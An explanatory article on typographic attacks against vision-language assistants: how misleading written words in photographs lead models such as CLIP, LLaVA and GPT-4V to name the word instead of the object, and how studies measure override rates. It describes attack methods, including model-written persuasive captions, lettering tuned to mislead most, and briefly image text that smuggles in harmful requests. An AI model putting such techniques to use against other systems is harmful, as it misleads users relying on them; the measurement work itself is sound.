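# How often written text overrides visual evidence in vision-language assistants

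## What does it mean for a written word to override an image?

A vision-language assistant is a chat model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People show it photographs of products, rooms, streets and screens and ask what is in them. Many of these photographs contain writing, which occasionally contradicts what the picture plainly shows. When that happens, the assistant often answers based on the word rather than the object, though how often depends on the model, the picture and the question.

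*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of photographs of everyday objects with handwritten sticky notes beside them. In one photograph, the object is a clock and the note reads "taxi". The assistant receives the photograph with a forced-choice question, "What entity is depicted in the image?", the options (a) clock and (b) taxi, and an instruction to reply with the letter alone. The right answer is (a). Nothing in the photograph looks like a taxi, so only the note suggests (b). An assistant could also pick (b) by guessing, so the researchers ask the same question with the writing covered up. Every assistant they tested then picked the object at least 97 percent of the time, which more or less rules out guessing.

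A conflict image contains a written word that contradicts what the rest of the image shows. The same image with the word covered is a clean image. The override rate is the share of conflict images for which the assistant answers with the written word, though studies differ in how they compute it.

Reading the note is a mistake only when the assistant substitutes the word for the object. An assistant that can answer in its own words might reply that the picture shows a clock with the word "taxi" on a note, which is a better answer than "a clock".

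### How an assistant is built

In most assistants, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a small connecting network passes them to a language model, called the language backbone, which writes the answer. The design is easiest to follow in LLaVA, an early open assistant built from two existing models and described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

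LLaVA's encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The backbone is a language model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a vector of a fixed length, so it cannot use the image vectors directly. LLaVA therefore multiplies the image features Z by a matrix W to get H = W · Z, whose vectors have the same length as the word vectors. The backbone processes these as extra tokens placed before or after the user's question. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image tokens, the question and the answer so far.

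Liu and colleagues trained this arrangement in two stages. They first adjusted only the matrix W, using 595,000 images and their captions, to map image vectors to useful positions among the word vectors. They then adjusted W and the backbone together on 158,000 example requests and answers about images. This second stage, called instruction tuning, turns the model into an assistant. Their own test compares LLaVA's answers with those of a text-only GPT-4 working from written descriptions of the images. LLaVA scored 85.1 on it with instruction tuning and 21.5 without.

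Two details of that training bear on the taxi note. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged in both stages, so LLaVA inherited its treatment of writing. A text-only language model wrote the example answers from human captions and lists of object positions, without the pictures, so a word on a sign could enter those answers only if somebody had mentioned it in a caption. The examples probably taught LLaVA very little about writing that contradicts a scene, although this is an inference from how Liu and colleagues made the data, and they did not measure it.

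Later assistants keep the same basic design but change the details. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how training also adjusts the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, while the patch vectors still go into the backbone's input like any other token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its successor, Qwen3-VL, combines four neighbouring features into one image token and also feeds features from several depths of the encoder into several layers of the backbone. Qwen3.5 learned from mixed text, images and video instead of having vision added to a text-only model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that its encoder's output still joins the language tokens in one stream.

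### Why the object and the word both reach the backbone

Some patches of the photograph cover the clock face and others cover the note. The encoder produces vectors for all of them, and nothing in the design filters out the writing. It shouldn't, because users also want assistants to read menus and receipts.

Written and visual information look surprisingly similar once they reach a model's language backbone. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that four models use to read words in pictures. Attention heads are components of the language backbone that fetch information from earlier tokens while the model produces the next one. To find the heads responsible for reading, the researchers printed random English words on photographs, asked the models to transcribe them, and measured how much each head contributed to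 producing the right word. When they disabled the top 10 percent of heads by this measure, the models could no longer do the task.

These heads read pictures as well as text. When Feucht and colleagues pointed them at a patch containing the printed word "bike", Qwen3-VL-8B output "bike", and when they pointed them at a patch showing a bird's wing, it output "feathers". They could extract such meanings from the image tokens at the first layer of the backbone. They could also change the meanings by editing the vectors in the part of the space that the heads read, which made a smaller Qwen3-VL model describe an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem.

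So a written "taxi" and a photographed taxi can reach the answer by the same route and in a similar form. To tell them apart, the backbone has to connect the word with further information, such as the yellow square of paper it sits on. This kind of connection can fail even without a contradiction. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a photograph of a fridge that held yogurt and, separately, strawberries. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. They suggested that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", capturing its contents but not the relations between them.

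### The origin in CLIP

The problem predates vision-language assistants. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a caption. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. To classify a picture, a user gives CLIP a list of captions and takes the one with the highest score. CLIP also gained some ability to read during training.

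In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single units in CLIP that responded both to a thing and to its written name. One of them reacted to spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to the printed word "spider". This suggested an easy way to mislead the model. When the researchers attached a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in that label than in the correct one. OpenAI wrote in *multimodal neurons*, its own account of the work, that the method needs "no more technology than pen and paper". The researchers called this a typographic attack, and the literature now uses the term for any misleading word added to an image, whether or not anyone means harm.

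The apple is a single example, so Goh and colleagues also automated the test. They printed a word eight times across each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the model's top label changed to the target label. The word "trash" changed the label to "waste container" 95 percent of the time, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 47 percent of the time, and a row of dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" 36 percent of the time. The lettering altered only about 7 or 8 percent of the pixels. These percentages are in effect early override rates, and they vary widely with the choice of text.

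Goh and colleagues compared the behaviour to the Stroop effect. People naming the colour of ink are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour. Psychologists call such a pairing incongruent and a matching one congruent. CLIP cannot slow down for the harder case as people can, and its error rate on incongruent colour words was very high.

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suspect that CLIP learns to confuse written words with the things they name from its training photographs. Text on products, signs and labels usually sits next to whatever it names, so a model that treats the word as evidence for the thing will mostly be right. They also found that CLIP could match pictures of nonsense strings to the correct spelling, which suggests that it handles letters partly apart from meanings. They then trained a mathematical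 projection to remove the spelling information from CLIP's features. This reduced the accuracy CLIP lost when a random string was printed on a photograph from 24 percentage points to 10, but it also lowered accuracy on photographs without added text by about 6 points.

It is less clear how much of a word's meaning the encoder extracts, as opposed to its spelling. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) compared words that look different but mean the same with words that look alike but differ in meaning, following both through the layers of such models. Most of the apparent growth in comprehension came from telling letter shapes apart, and meanings separated clearly only in the final block. If that is right, then in assistants that take their features from earlier layers, the backbone may partly have to connect the letters t-a-x-i to the idea of a taxi.

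Many early assistants, including LLaVA, used CLIP's encoder, and encoders of this type remain the most popular choice according to *Scope* (2025). There is fairly direct evidence that assistants inherit the weakness from the encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces it to specific encoder components that carry a disproportionate share of the information about written words. Intervening on those components, without retraining, made several recent assistants more accurate on questions about images with misleading text.

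### Why an assistant might do better than CLIP

CLIP can only score the captions it is given. If a picture contains an apple and the word "iPod", CLIP has some reason to score both "apple" and "iPod" highly, but only one can rank first. A caption such as "an apple with a note that says iPod" might score higher than either, but someone would have to include it in advance. An assistant can write that description unprompted, naming both the object and the word, so it doesn't have to choose between them. A forced-choice test removes this option, which matters when interpreting any rate measured that way.

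The question asked about a picture can change which part of the picture an assistant uses. Feucht and colleagues show this in a small Qwen3-VL model with a subtitled picture of a mouse. The model's reading heads attended to the subtitle when it was asked for a transcription, and the same heads attended to the mouse when it was asked which animal was in the image. "What entity is depicted?" ought to direct them to the clock similarly.

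Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence to their question warning the assistants not to be fooled by typographic attacks, but the results hardly changed. A general warning is a weaker aid than a question about a particular thing, because it doesn't indicate where to look.

### False text in the prompt, and commands in the image

Contradictory text can also reach an assistant through the prompt. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models photographs with false typed descriptions. On general questions about photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 71 percent, and that of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, fell from 79 to 29 percent. Writing inside an image can also work as an instruction, and *QuISE* (2026) distinguishes misleading labels from text used to smuggle in a harmful request or replace the user's task with another.

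The taxi note involves neither, because the user has typed nothing false and the note contains no request. The note is another visible object in the scene, and a person looking at the photograph would read it and still say "clock".

### Ordinary photographs

Text that overrides an image matters even when nobody is planning an attack. Westerhoff and colleagues chose sticky notes because offices, classrooms and shops are full of them. Text also appears on packaging in kitchens and on signs in streets. People reuse containers, so a biscuit tin may hold sewing things, and a box printed with the word "bananas" may hold books. Someone who photographs the open tin and asks what is inside wants the assistant to name the needles and thread.

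Most labels are accurate, and the wording on a carton is often the best evidence of what it contains, so an assistant that ignored labels would perform worse. This also makes it hard to notice in normal use when an assistant relies too heavily on text. Such an assistant gives the same answer as one that examines the object whenever the label and the object agree, so telling them apart requires conflict images, in which the two disagree.

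An override rate applies only to images where the text and the picture conflict, so it is not the share of everyday answers that are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one photograph in fifty contains a word that contradicts what the user is asking about, and that the assistant follows the word in 40 percent of those cases. It would then make this error on 0.8 percent of photographs. Any single user would rarely see the error, but a widely used product would make it many times. The share of photographs with a conflict will vary a lot with the setting, and is probably much higher in a stockroom full of reused boxes than in holiday pictures.

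## How is the override rate measured?

The direct way to measure an override rate is to count the answers that give the written word:

override rate = answers that give the written word ÷ number of conflict images

Many studies publish only accuracies, the share of images for which the assistant names the right object, and leave readers to infer the override rate. Researchers usually combine these accuracies in one of three ways:

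accuracy drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on conflict images

relative loss = accuracy drop ÷ accuracy on clean images

congruent–incongruent difference = accuracy with a matching word − accuracy with a contradicting word

The four measures can give quite different numbers for the same assistant.

### What each measure leaves out

The override rate does not correct for guessing. An assistant that chose at random between "clock" and "taxi" would have an override rate of 50 percent even if it never read the note. Its accuracy drop would be zero, because it would be just as inaccurate with the note covered.

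The accuracy drop, however, does not show how often the assistant answered with the written word, because text can also cause other mistakes. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of error by asking 20 models to guess the map coordinates of photographs. They edited the signs in each photograph to make several versions, including one without the text, one with unrelated text and one with the name of a place on another continent. Compared with the text-free version, unrelated text moved the average guess 959 km further from the true location, and a false place name moved it 1,577 km further. Depending on the model, only 6.5 to 20.1 percent of guesses landed within 50 km of the place named on the sign.

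A large loss of accuracy is fairly weak evidence that a model adopted the word. But the comparison is imperfect because the unrelated text was meant to be in a different language or script, and a sign in Thai is also a hint about location. The 50 km limit also misses cases where a model followed the sign to the country it suggested but chose the wrong city.

Relative loss adjusts for starting accuracy. An assistant that drops 10 points loses about a tenth of its right answers if it starts at 95 percent, and a quarter if it starts at 40 percent. But the ratio alone doesn't show what the starting accuracy was.

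The congruent–incongruent difference comes from psychology. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, used it to test 47 models. They added a sentence such as "This is a truck" to a picture of a car (incongruent), then replaced it with "This is a car" (congruent) in the same place and lettering. Across their simpler tasks, average accuracy was 85.2 percent on congruent images and 56.7 percent on incongruent ones, a difference of 28.5 points. Some of those tasks involve distracting symbols rather than words. For words and sentences laid over objects, the difference was 20 to 24 points.

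This measure mixes the help from a matching word with the harm from a contradicting one:

difference = (congruent accuracy − clean accuracy) + (clean accuracy − incongruent accuracy)

The override rate can also be measured as a drop in accuracy, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. Suppose an assistant scores 70 percent without text, 90 percent with a matching word and 50 percent with a contradicting one. Accuracy is 40 points lower with the contradicting word than with the matching one, but the contradicting word accounts for only 20 of those points. The two baselines give nearly the same drop when the objects are easy to recognize, because a matching word can add at most one point to an accuracy of 99 percent.

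### Why the answer format matters

If a question offers only two options, the object and the word, and the assistant always picks one of them, every wrong answer is the word. The override rate is therefore 100 percent minus the accuracy on conflict images. Westerhoff and colleagues' clock and taxi question works this way.

When an assistant chooses from more than two options, a wrong answer may be neither the object nor the written word. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods of choosing a misleading word. Each image carried text from only one method, but the answer options included the true class and the words from all the methods. An assistant that sees a Jeep with the word "Audi" might answer "Fiat", which is wrong but not an override. The researchers define a successful attack as one in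 which the model gives the pasted class, but they report their results as accuracies. LLaVA 1.5 was right on 27.3 percent of images that carried a randomly chosen class name, so its override rate on those images could be anything up to 72.7 percent.

Open-ended answers need a scoring rule, because an assistant may write "a wall clock", "a timepiece" or a whole sentence. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, devised one for RIO-Bench, a test that adds misleading words to photographs of everyday scenes. They ask "What objects can be seen in the image?" and then use CLIP's text encoder to compare the answer with a long list of class names. The rule looks only at the five names closest in meaning to the answer:

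score = (1 if a true class is among the five, otherwise 0) − (1 if the written word is among the five, otherwise 0)

In effect, the rule subtracts an answer's similarity to the written word from its similarity to the true class, but it counts each similarity only as yes (1) or no (0). An answer can therefore score only 1, 0 or −1. It scores 0 if it is close to both the object and the word, or to neither. Averages are ambiguous too. An average of 40 percent could mean that 40 percent of answers matched the object and none matched the word, or that 70 percent matched the object and 30 percent matched the word.

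The rule can also penalise a correct answer. If the object is a mug and the written word is "coffee cup", the answer "mug" may well put both names among the five closest and so score 0. Something like this seems to affect published scores. Waseda and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to resist misleading text. When the written word was a close relative of the true class, the trained model answered 98.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 43.1 percent on open-ended ones. Its open-ended score was 58.7 percent when the word was a distant relative. The multiple-choice results show no such drop for close relatives, so the scoring rule probably explains much of it.

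Sorting answers into categories avoids some of these problems. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models colour words printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink. They recorded whether each free-form answer gave only the ink colour, only the written colour, both or neither. BLIP-2, an early image-to-text model, named both colours for 31.1 percent of these images. A two-category rule would have to count those answers as wholly right or wholly wrong, although an answer such as "the word BLUE is written in red" describes the picture accurately. GIT, another early model, gave neither colour for 18.9 percent of the images, and a two-option question would have turned those answers into choices between the ink and the word.

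### A worked example

The accuracies from Westerhoff and colleagues make the conversion fairly simple. Suppose that the written word captures a share f of the images that the assistant would otherwise answer correctly. The assistant still gets the remainder right, so:

conflict accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − f)

f = 1 − (conflict accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

This measure, f, is the same as the relative loss. For GPT-4o, f = 1 − (96.82 ÷ 99.48), or 2.7 percent. The table compares f with the other measures for three assistants. All values are percentages except the accuracy drop, which is in percentage points.

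| Assistant | Clean accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Override rate | Accuracy drop | Relative loss (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 41.3 |

The override rate is slightly higher than f because it includes errors that the assistants would have made anyway.

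The formula assumes that adding the word never corrects an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. This is plausible because the only wrong option is the word itself, and writing it on a note should rarely steer an assistant away from that option. The assumption makes little difference when clean accuracy is this high. Even if the note had corrected every clean error, f would rise only to 3.2 percent for GPT-4o, 8.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.5 percent for LLaVA.

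The loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that the word "captured" these answers, because the note might instead confuse an assistant into guessing. Half of its guesses would be right, so a relative loss of 41 percent would require LLaVA to be confused by about 83 percent of the photographs. The two-option format can rule out this explanation only when accuracy falls clearly below 50 percent, since guessing alone would not push it that low. One LLaVA variant in the same test scored 39.5 percent, so it must have been choosing the word systematically.

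The rates also have sampling error, since another set of photographs would give somewhat different results. For a rate p measured on n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). GPT-4o's override rate of 3.2 percent on 1,162 images has a standard error of 0.5 points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 1 point either way. The margin is wider for rates closer to 50 percent, at about 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.8 points for LLaVA.

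These margins are probably too narrow, because the photographs are not fully independent. The notes use only 206 different words, so each word appears in five or six photographs on average, and nine people took all the pictures. If some words are especially misleading, or one person's handwriting is especially clear, the errors will cluster. If results for photographs with the same word had a correlation of 0.1, a figure invented for illustration, GPT-4o's margin would grow from 1.0 to about 1.2 points. A difference of a point or less is therefore a poor basis for ranking two assistants. The margins also leave out any effect of the question's wording. Westerhoff and colleagues used a single simple prompt, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

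### Small drops for the wrong reason

Adding a written word will lower accuracy only slightly if the assistant cannot read it, or if the assistant seldom recognises the object and so gives few correct answers even without the word. This floor effect can make a weak model look robust.

Qraitem and colleagues found that adding a randomly chosen class name to the image lowered the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, an early open assistant, only from 27.7 to 25.6 percent. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, fell from 72.7 to 66.0 percent. MiniGPT-4's relative loss was also smaller, at 8 percent against 9. Qraitem and colleagues call it the most robust of the four models they tested, but they attribute this to its poor reading. Its accuracy at identifying objects was low even without the added text.

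Guessing causes a similar distortion. An assistant that recognises half of the objects in a two-option test and guesses the rest has a clean accuracy of 75 percent. If the word captures a fifth of the objects it recognises and leaves its guesses unchanged, its accuracy falls to 65 percent. The relative loss is then 13 percent, below the true capture rate of 20 percent, because lucky guesses inflate the clean accuracy.

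In extreme cases the formula gives impossible values. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested CLIP-type models, and one small model scored 72.70 percent on clean images and 74.33 percent on conflict images. This makes f equal to −2.2 percent, but a word cannot capture a negative share of images. The gain is within sampling error and shows only that this model wasn't good enough for the test to measure much.

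Wang and colleagues found the same problem with the congruent–incongruent difference. In their hardest tasks, which combine two conflicts, small models could not do the task at all and scored at chance on both kinds of image, so they showed no difference. Larger models scored above chance on congruent images and below chance on incongruent ones. A researcher who looked only at the difference would wrongly conclude that the small models resisted the conflict better.

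The remedy is to report clean accuracy next to any loss in accuracy and to test reading separately from object recognition. To separate the two, Waseda and colleagues ask some questions about the objects in a photograph and others about its text.

### Is following the word always a mistake?

All of these measures count the written word as the wrong answer, but it is reasonable to trust the label on a closed box, even if the label turns out to be false. Li and colleagues found that text helped all 20 of their models work out where photographs were taken. On a 100-point scale that rewards closer guesses, the models scored an average of 9.4 points higher with the original signs than with the text removed.

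Whether an assistant should follow a word therefore depends on how strong the other evidence is. Suppose the clock's appearance favours "clock" over "taxi" by 10,000 to 1, and the note favours "taxi" by 20 to 1 (both numbers are invented). If the two are independent, together they still favour "clock" by 500 to 1. If the photograph were so blurred that the clock's appearance favoured "clock" by only 2 to 1, the same note would make "taxi" the better answer by 10 to 1.

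Tests such as Westerhoff and colleagues' address this objection by keeping the object in plain view. Their clean images confirm that the assistants can tell the object from the alternative. An assistant that then answers "taxi" has given more weight to the word on a scrap of paper than to a clock it can identify.

The wording of the question also matters. *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2022) describes typographic attacks on models like CLIP as "ambiguity attacks". These models receive a picture without a question, so recognising the text is as valid as recognising the object. But if an assistant is asked what entity the image depicts, "taxi" is a wrong answer because the photograph shows no taxi.

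This defence is weaker when the answer is hard to see. Qraitem and colleagues used photographs of aircraft, cars, flowers, food and pets, and asked for the particular model, species, dish or breed. LLaVA 1.5 identified only 26.1 percent of the aircraft without any added text. The researchers put the misleading text in white margins above and below the photograph to avoid covering anything important, so it looks rather like a caption. An assistant that usually can't identify the aircraft has good reason to trust a caption, so a wrong answer here is weaker evidence of a fault than a wrong answer about the clock.

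The defence fails when the picture doesn't settle the question. Even when a jar of white powder is in full view, nobody can tell from a photograph whether it holds salt or sugar, so the label is the best guide. A photograph of an unfamiliar street often doesn't settle where the street is either, so Li and colleagues' test is partly about weighing evidence.

An ambiguous question can also make the override rate hard to interpret. Teker and colleagues asked "What color is the word in this image?", which they describe as deliberately underspecified because it could refer to the ink or to the colour the word names. They counted only the ink colour as correct. A model that answered "red" when shown the word "RED" in blue ink may have ignored the ink or understood the question differently.

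## How often did the first assistants, of 2023 and 2024, follow the word?

The first widely used assistants often followed a misleading word, and on some tests they did so more than half the time. GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP (an open assistant that adds instruction tuning to BLIP-2) all came out in 2023. Newer models replaced them long ago, so their rates are a poor guide to any assistant in use today. The rates matter mainly because two research groups tested some of the same models and ranked them differently, for reasons that also affect later comparisons. Westerhoff and colleagues found the same weakness in later assistants, including the LLaVA family.

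### Misleading captions on aircraft, cars, flowers, food and pets

In a 2024 study, Qraitem and colleagues took up to 1,000 photographs from each of five standard datasets and asked the assistants to pick the exact aircraft, car, flower, dish or breed from a numbered list in random order. They told the assistants to reply with only a number, and counted an answer as right if it contained the correct one. They put the misleading text in white margins because a word pasted at a random spot, as in earlier tests of CLIP, can cover evidence such as a car's logo.

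The simplest text was the name of a wrong class, picked at random. Qraitem and colleagues suspected that a better-chosen word would mislead the models more, so in other versions they had CLIP, a language model or a vision-language model pick a class that resembled the true one. They also asked a model to propose a misleading class and write a description to support it. They call these texts "self-generated" because an assistant such as GPT-4V can write the text that misleads it.

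The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, in percent. A vision-language model wrote the descriptions in the last column.

| Assistant | No text | Random class | Similar class, picked by CLIP | Similar class, picked by a vision-language model | Class with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 39.0 | 50.9 | 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
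| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.3 | 22.4 |

Because the list of options stayed the same whichever text a photograph carried, the differences along each row are due to the text.

Random names had little effect on GPT-4V, lowering its score by 6.7 points, but similar names picked by CLIP lowered it by 34 points. This makes sense if GPT-4V uses both the written name and the image. A large airliner in a photograph is easy to tell apart from a small propeller plane, but much harder to tell apart from a neighbouring model in the same series.

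Descriptions lowered accuracy the most, though for GPT-4V the effect depended heavily on which model wrote them. GPT-4V's accuracy was 58.2 percent with descriptions from a language model, no worse than with a similar class name from the same source, but 31.8 percent with descriptions from a vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5 scored low with both sets of descriptions, 11.5 percent with one and 9.9 percent with the other. The exact effect of the descriptive wording is unclear because the model that wrote each description also chose the class, and a different class could account for some of the difference.

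These accuracies do not give exact override rates, but LLaVA's are low enough to show that it was following the text. There were at most seven options (the true class and one from each of six methods), so random guessing would be right at least 14 percent of the time, and an assistant that the text had only confused would do no worse. LLaVA scored below that rate on four of the five datasets when the pictures included descriptions, and got only 6.3 percent of the pets right.

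For ordinary photographs, the columns for plain class names are probably more relevant than the last column, because people don't write persuasive false descriptions on objects like reused biscuit tins. The label on a tin tends to name something that could plausibly be inside, so it may be closer to a similar class than to a random one.

### Was LLaVA twice as easy to mislead as GPT-4V?

Qraitem and colleagues compare how much the descriptions reduced each model's accuracy, giving a loss of 41 for GPT-4V and 80 for LLaVA-1.5. The 41 is a drop in percentage points and the 80 is a relative loss in percent, so the two figures don't show that LLaVA was about twice as vulnerable.

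In points, the two models lost the same amount:

GPT-4V: 72.7 − 31.8 = 40.9

LLaVA-1.5: 50.8 − 9.9 = 40.9

GPT-4V lost 56 percent of its starting accuracy, and LLaVA lost just over 80 percent. GPT-4V still did better, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 41 and 80.

The ranking of the other models also depends on the measure. InstructBLIP lost the most points (45.3), but its relative loss of 75 percent was slightly below LLaVA's. With random class names, the relative losses were 9 percent for GPT-4V, 46 percent for LLaVA and 55 percent for InstructBLIP. GPT-4V therefore had a large advantage when the class names were random, but only a modest one when the text was carefully chosen.

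An early abstract of this work reported a 33 percent performance loss, while the 2024 workshop version, *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Text*, reports a loss of up to 60 percent of baseline performance. The figures differ because the first is in percentage points and the second is relative to the baseline. Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell from 52.9 percent without text to 19.7 percent with descriptions, a drop of 33 points, or about 63 percent of the baseline.

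MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by only 5.3 points even with the descriptions, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model read text poorly and had low accuracy to begin with. It identified 19.7 percent of the aircraft, not far above guessing, both without text and with a random name in the margins.

A low starting score can't be the whole explanation, though. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the other main study of these early models, tested a version of MiniGPT-4 on easier questions. The model scored well on clean images and still lost only 5.5 points when words were added. Either it could not read the words or it gave them little weight, and asking it to transcribe them would help show which.

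### Random words printed on everyday photographs

Cheng and colleagues built their test, TypoD, from existing collections of images and questions. It has four tasks: naming objects, identifying colours, counting, and answering questions that need everyday knowledge. They printed a wrong answer on each photograph. The object photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the wrong answer was another of its 1,000 categories, picked at random. For example, a photograph of a rabbit might have the word "cockroach" printed on it. The smaller version has 1,570 images and the larger one has 20,000.

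The assistant had to reply with the letter of either the right answer or the printed one, so the override rate is 100 percent minus the accuracy on conflict images. The table shows results on the smaller version, in percent.

| Task | Assistant | Clean accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Override rate | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.8 | 35.6 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| Objects | InstructBLIP | 97.8 | 66.4 | 33.6 | 32.1 |
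| Colours | LLaVA-1.5 | 89.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 32.3 |
| Colours | InstructBLIP | 86.8 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Counting | LLaVA-1.5 | 74.7 | 39.7 | 60.3 | 46.8 |
| Counting | InstructBLIP | 84.2 | 58.4 | 41.6 | 30.6 |
| Everyday knowledge | LLaVA-1.5 | 88.3 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | InstructBLIP | 83.3 | 59.4 | 40.6 | 28.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 named nearly every object correctly when there was no added word, which shows that it could recognise the objects. When a word was added, it followed the word almost two times in three, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way on 500 object photographs. Its accuracy with the added word was well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so confusion alone can't explain the result.

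LLaVA miscounted about a quarter of the clean images, so its relative loss (47 percent) is a better guide than its override rate (60 percent) to how often the printed number changed its answer.

### How much the lettering matters

The rates in the table are close to a worst case for random words, because Cheng and colleagues first tested different sizes, opacities, colours and positions for the lettering, then used the settings that misled the models most in the main test.

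The word's opacity made the largest difference. When the letters were 20 percent opaque, LLaVA-1.5 identified 97.6 percent of the objects correctly, as if the word were not there. Its accuracy fell to 86.8 percent at 40 percent opacity, 50.8 percent at 60 percent opacity, and 39.6 percent with solid letters. The override rate for the same model and task therefore ranged from about 2 percent to about 60 percent, depending only on how faint the word was.

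Position and colour had smaller effects. LLaVA scored 39.2 percent with the word near the middle of the picture and 63.4 percent with it in the bottom right corner. Its accuracy fell to 37.8 percent with yellow letters and to 58.8 percent with dark orange ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that more visible words are more misleading. The effect is large enough that comparing rates from different studies can mislead unless one checks what the text looked like.

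Even the smallest letters, which Cheng and colleagues give as 3 pixels, cut LLaVA's accuracy on objects from 97.8 to 81.2 percent. The answer options may have helped the model recognize the word, since they included it, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

### Why InstructBLIP looks sturdier in one study

InstructBLIP's relative loss was about half of LLaVA's on TypoD's object task, but larger than LLaVA's in Qraitem and colleagues' test with random class names. The most likely reason is that InstructBLIP had trouble reading the lettering in TypoD.

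The font-size results support the explanation that InstructBLIP couldn't make out small words. With letters of 9 pixels, LLaVA lost between 22 and 50 points on the four tasks, while InstructBLIP lost at most 3.4. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell sharply only with larger letters, dropping on objects from 94.8 percent at 9 pixels to 72.8 at 12 and 62.2 at 15. If it had recognised the small words and disregarded them, it would have had little reason to start following them when they got slightly bigger.

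BLIP-2, the model InstructBLIP builds on, shows the same pattern. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that 9-pixel letters left its accuracy on objects unchanged at about 96 percent, while 15-pixel letters reduced it to about 80 percent. The pattern probably comes from how the two models process images, which is much the same in both. Image resolution is one possible reason. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide and InstructBLIP's standard encoder takes images 224 pixels wide, so 9-pixel letters on a photograph 500 pixels wide would shrink to about 6 pixels for LLaVA and 4 for InstructBLIP.

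Qraitem and colleagues put their text on plain white strips, where no background interferes with the letters. If InstructBLIP could read this text, poor reading would no longer protect it as it did in TypoD. Without text, LLaVA and InstructBLIP each identified 26.1 percent of the aircraft, so their results are easy to compare. Adding a random name reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 11.8 percent and InstructBLIP's to 4.7 percent.

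InstructBLIP's worse average comes from aircraft and from food, where random names made it lose half of its right answers and LLaVA a quarter. On cars, flowers and pets, the two models' relative losses differ by less than 4 percentage points. When the text included a description, LLaVA lost slightly more. InstructBLIP was therefore not generally the weaker of the two.

The models' ability to read the words may not explain all the TypoD results either. With 15-pixel text, InstructBLIP did worse than LLaVA on colours (58.6 against 63.9 percent) but stayed 22 points ahead on objects. Perhaps it still missed some words at that size, or perhaps it did give objects more weight. Cheng and colleagues also used different language backbones, comparing a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP.

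### Asking for a description first

Cheng and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 followed the word much less when the prompt made it describe the picture. They got the idea from an experiment with CLIP on 500 ImageNet photographs that had random words written on them. When CLIP had to choose between "an image of" the object and "an image of" the written word, a smaller version's accuracy fell from 99 percent on clean photographs to 66 percent, and a larger version's fell to 38 percent. The researchers then added two longer captions. One named the object and the other named the false class, and both mentioned the word written on top. With these captions added, both versions scored 96 percent.

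The longer captions help because both mention the lettering, so it no longer favours either one, and CLIP's choice depends on what else the picture shows. Cheng and colleagues infer that the short captions are at fault and CLIP's encoder is not, which goes a little too far. Their result shows that information about the object survives in the encoder's output, but the later interventions on encoder components suggest that the encoder can still give writing too much prominence.

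An assistant can write the longer caption itself. When Cheng and colleagues simply told LLaVA-1.5 to answer by letter, its average gap between clean and conflict images was about 42 points. They then tried three prompts that directed it towards the visual content of the picture. Two reduced the gap to 31.6 and 24.1 points, and the third, which asked for a description before the answer, reduced it to 18.2. LLaVA is probably less likely to answer "cockroach" once it has written that the picture shows a rabbit.

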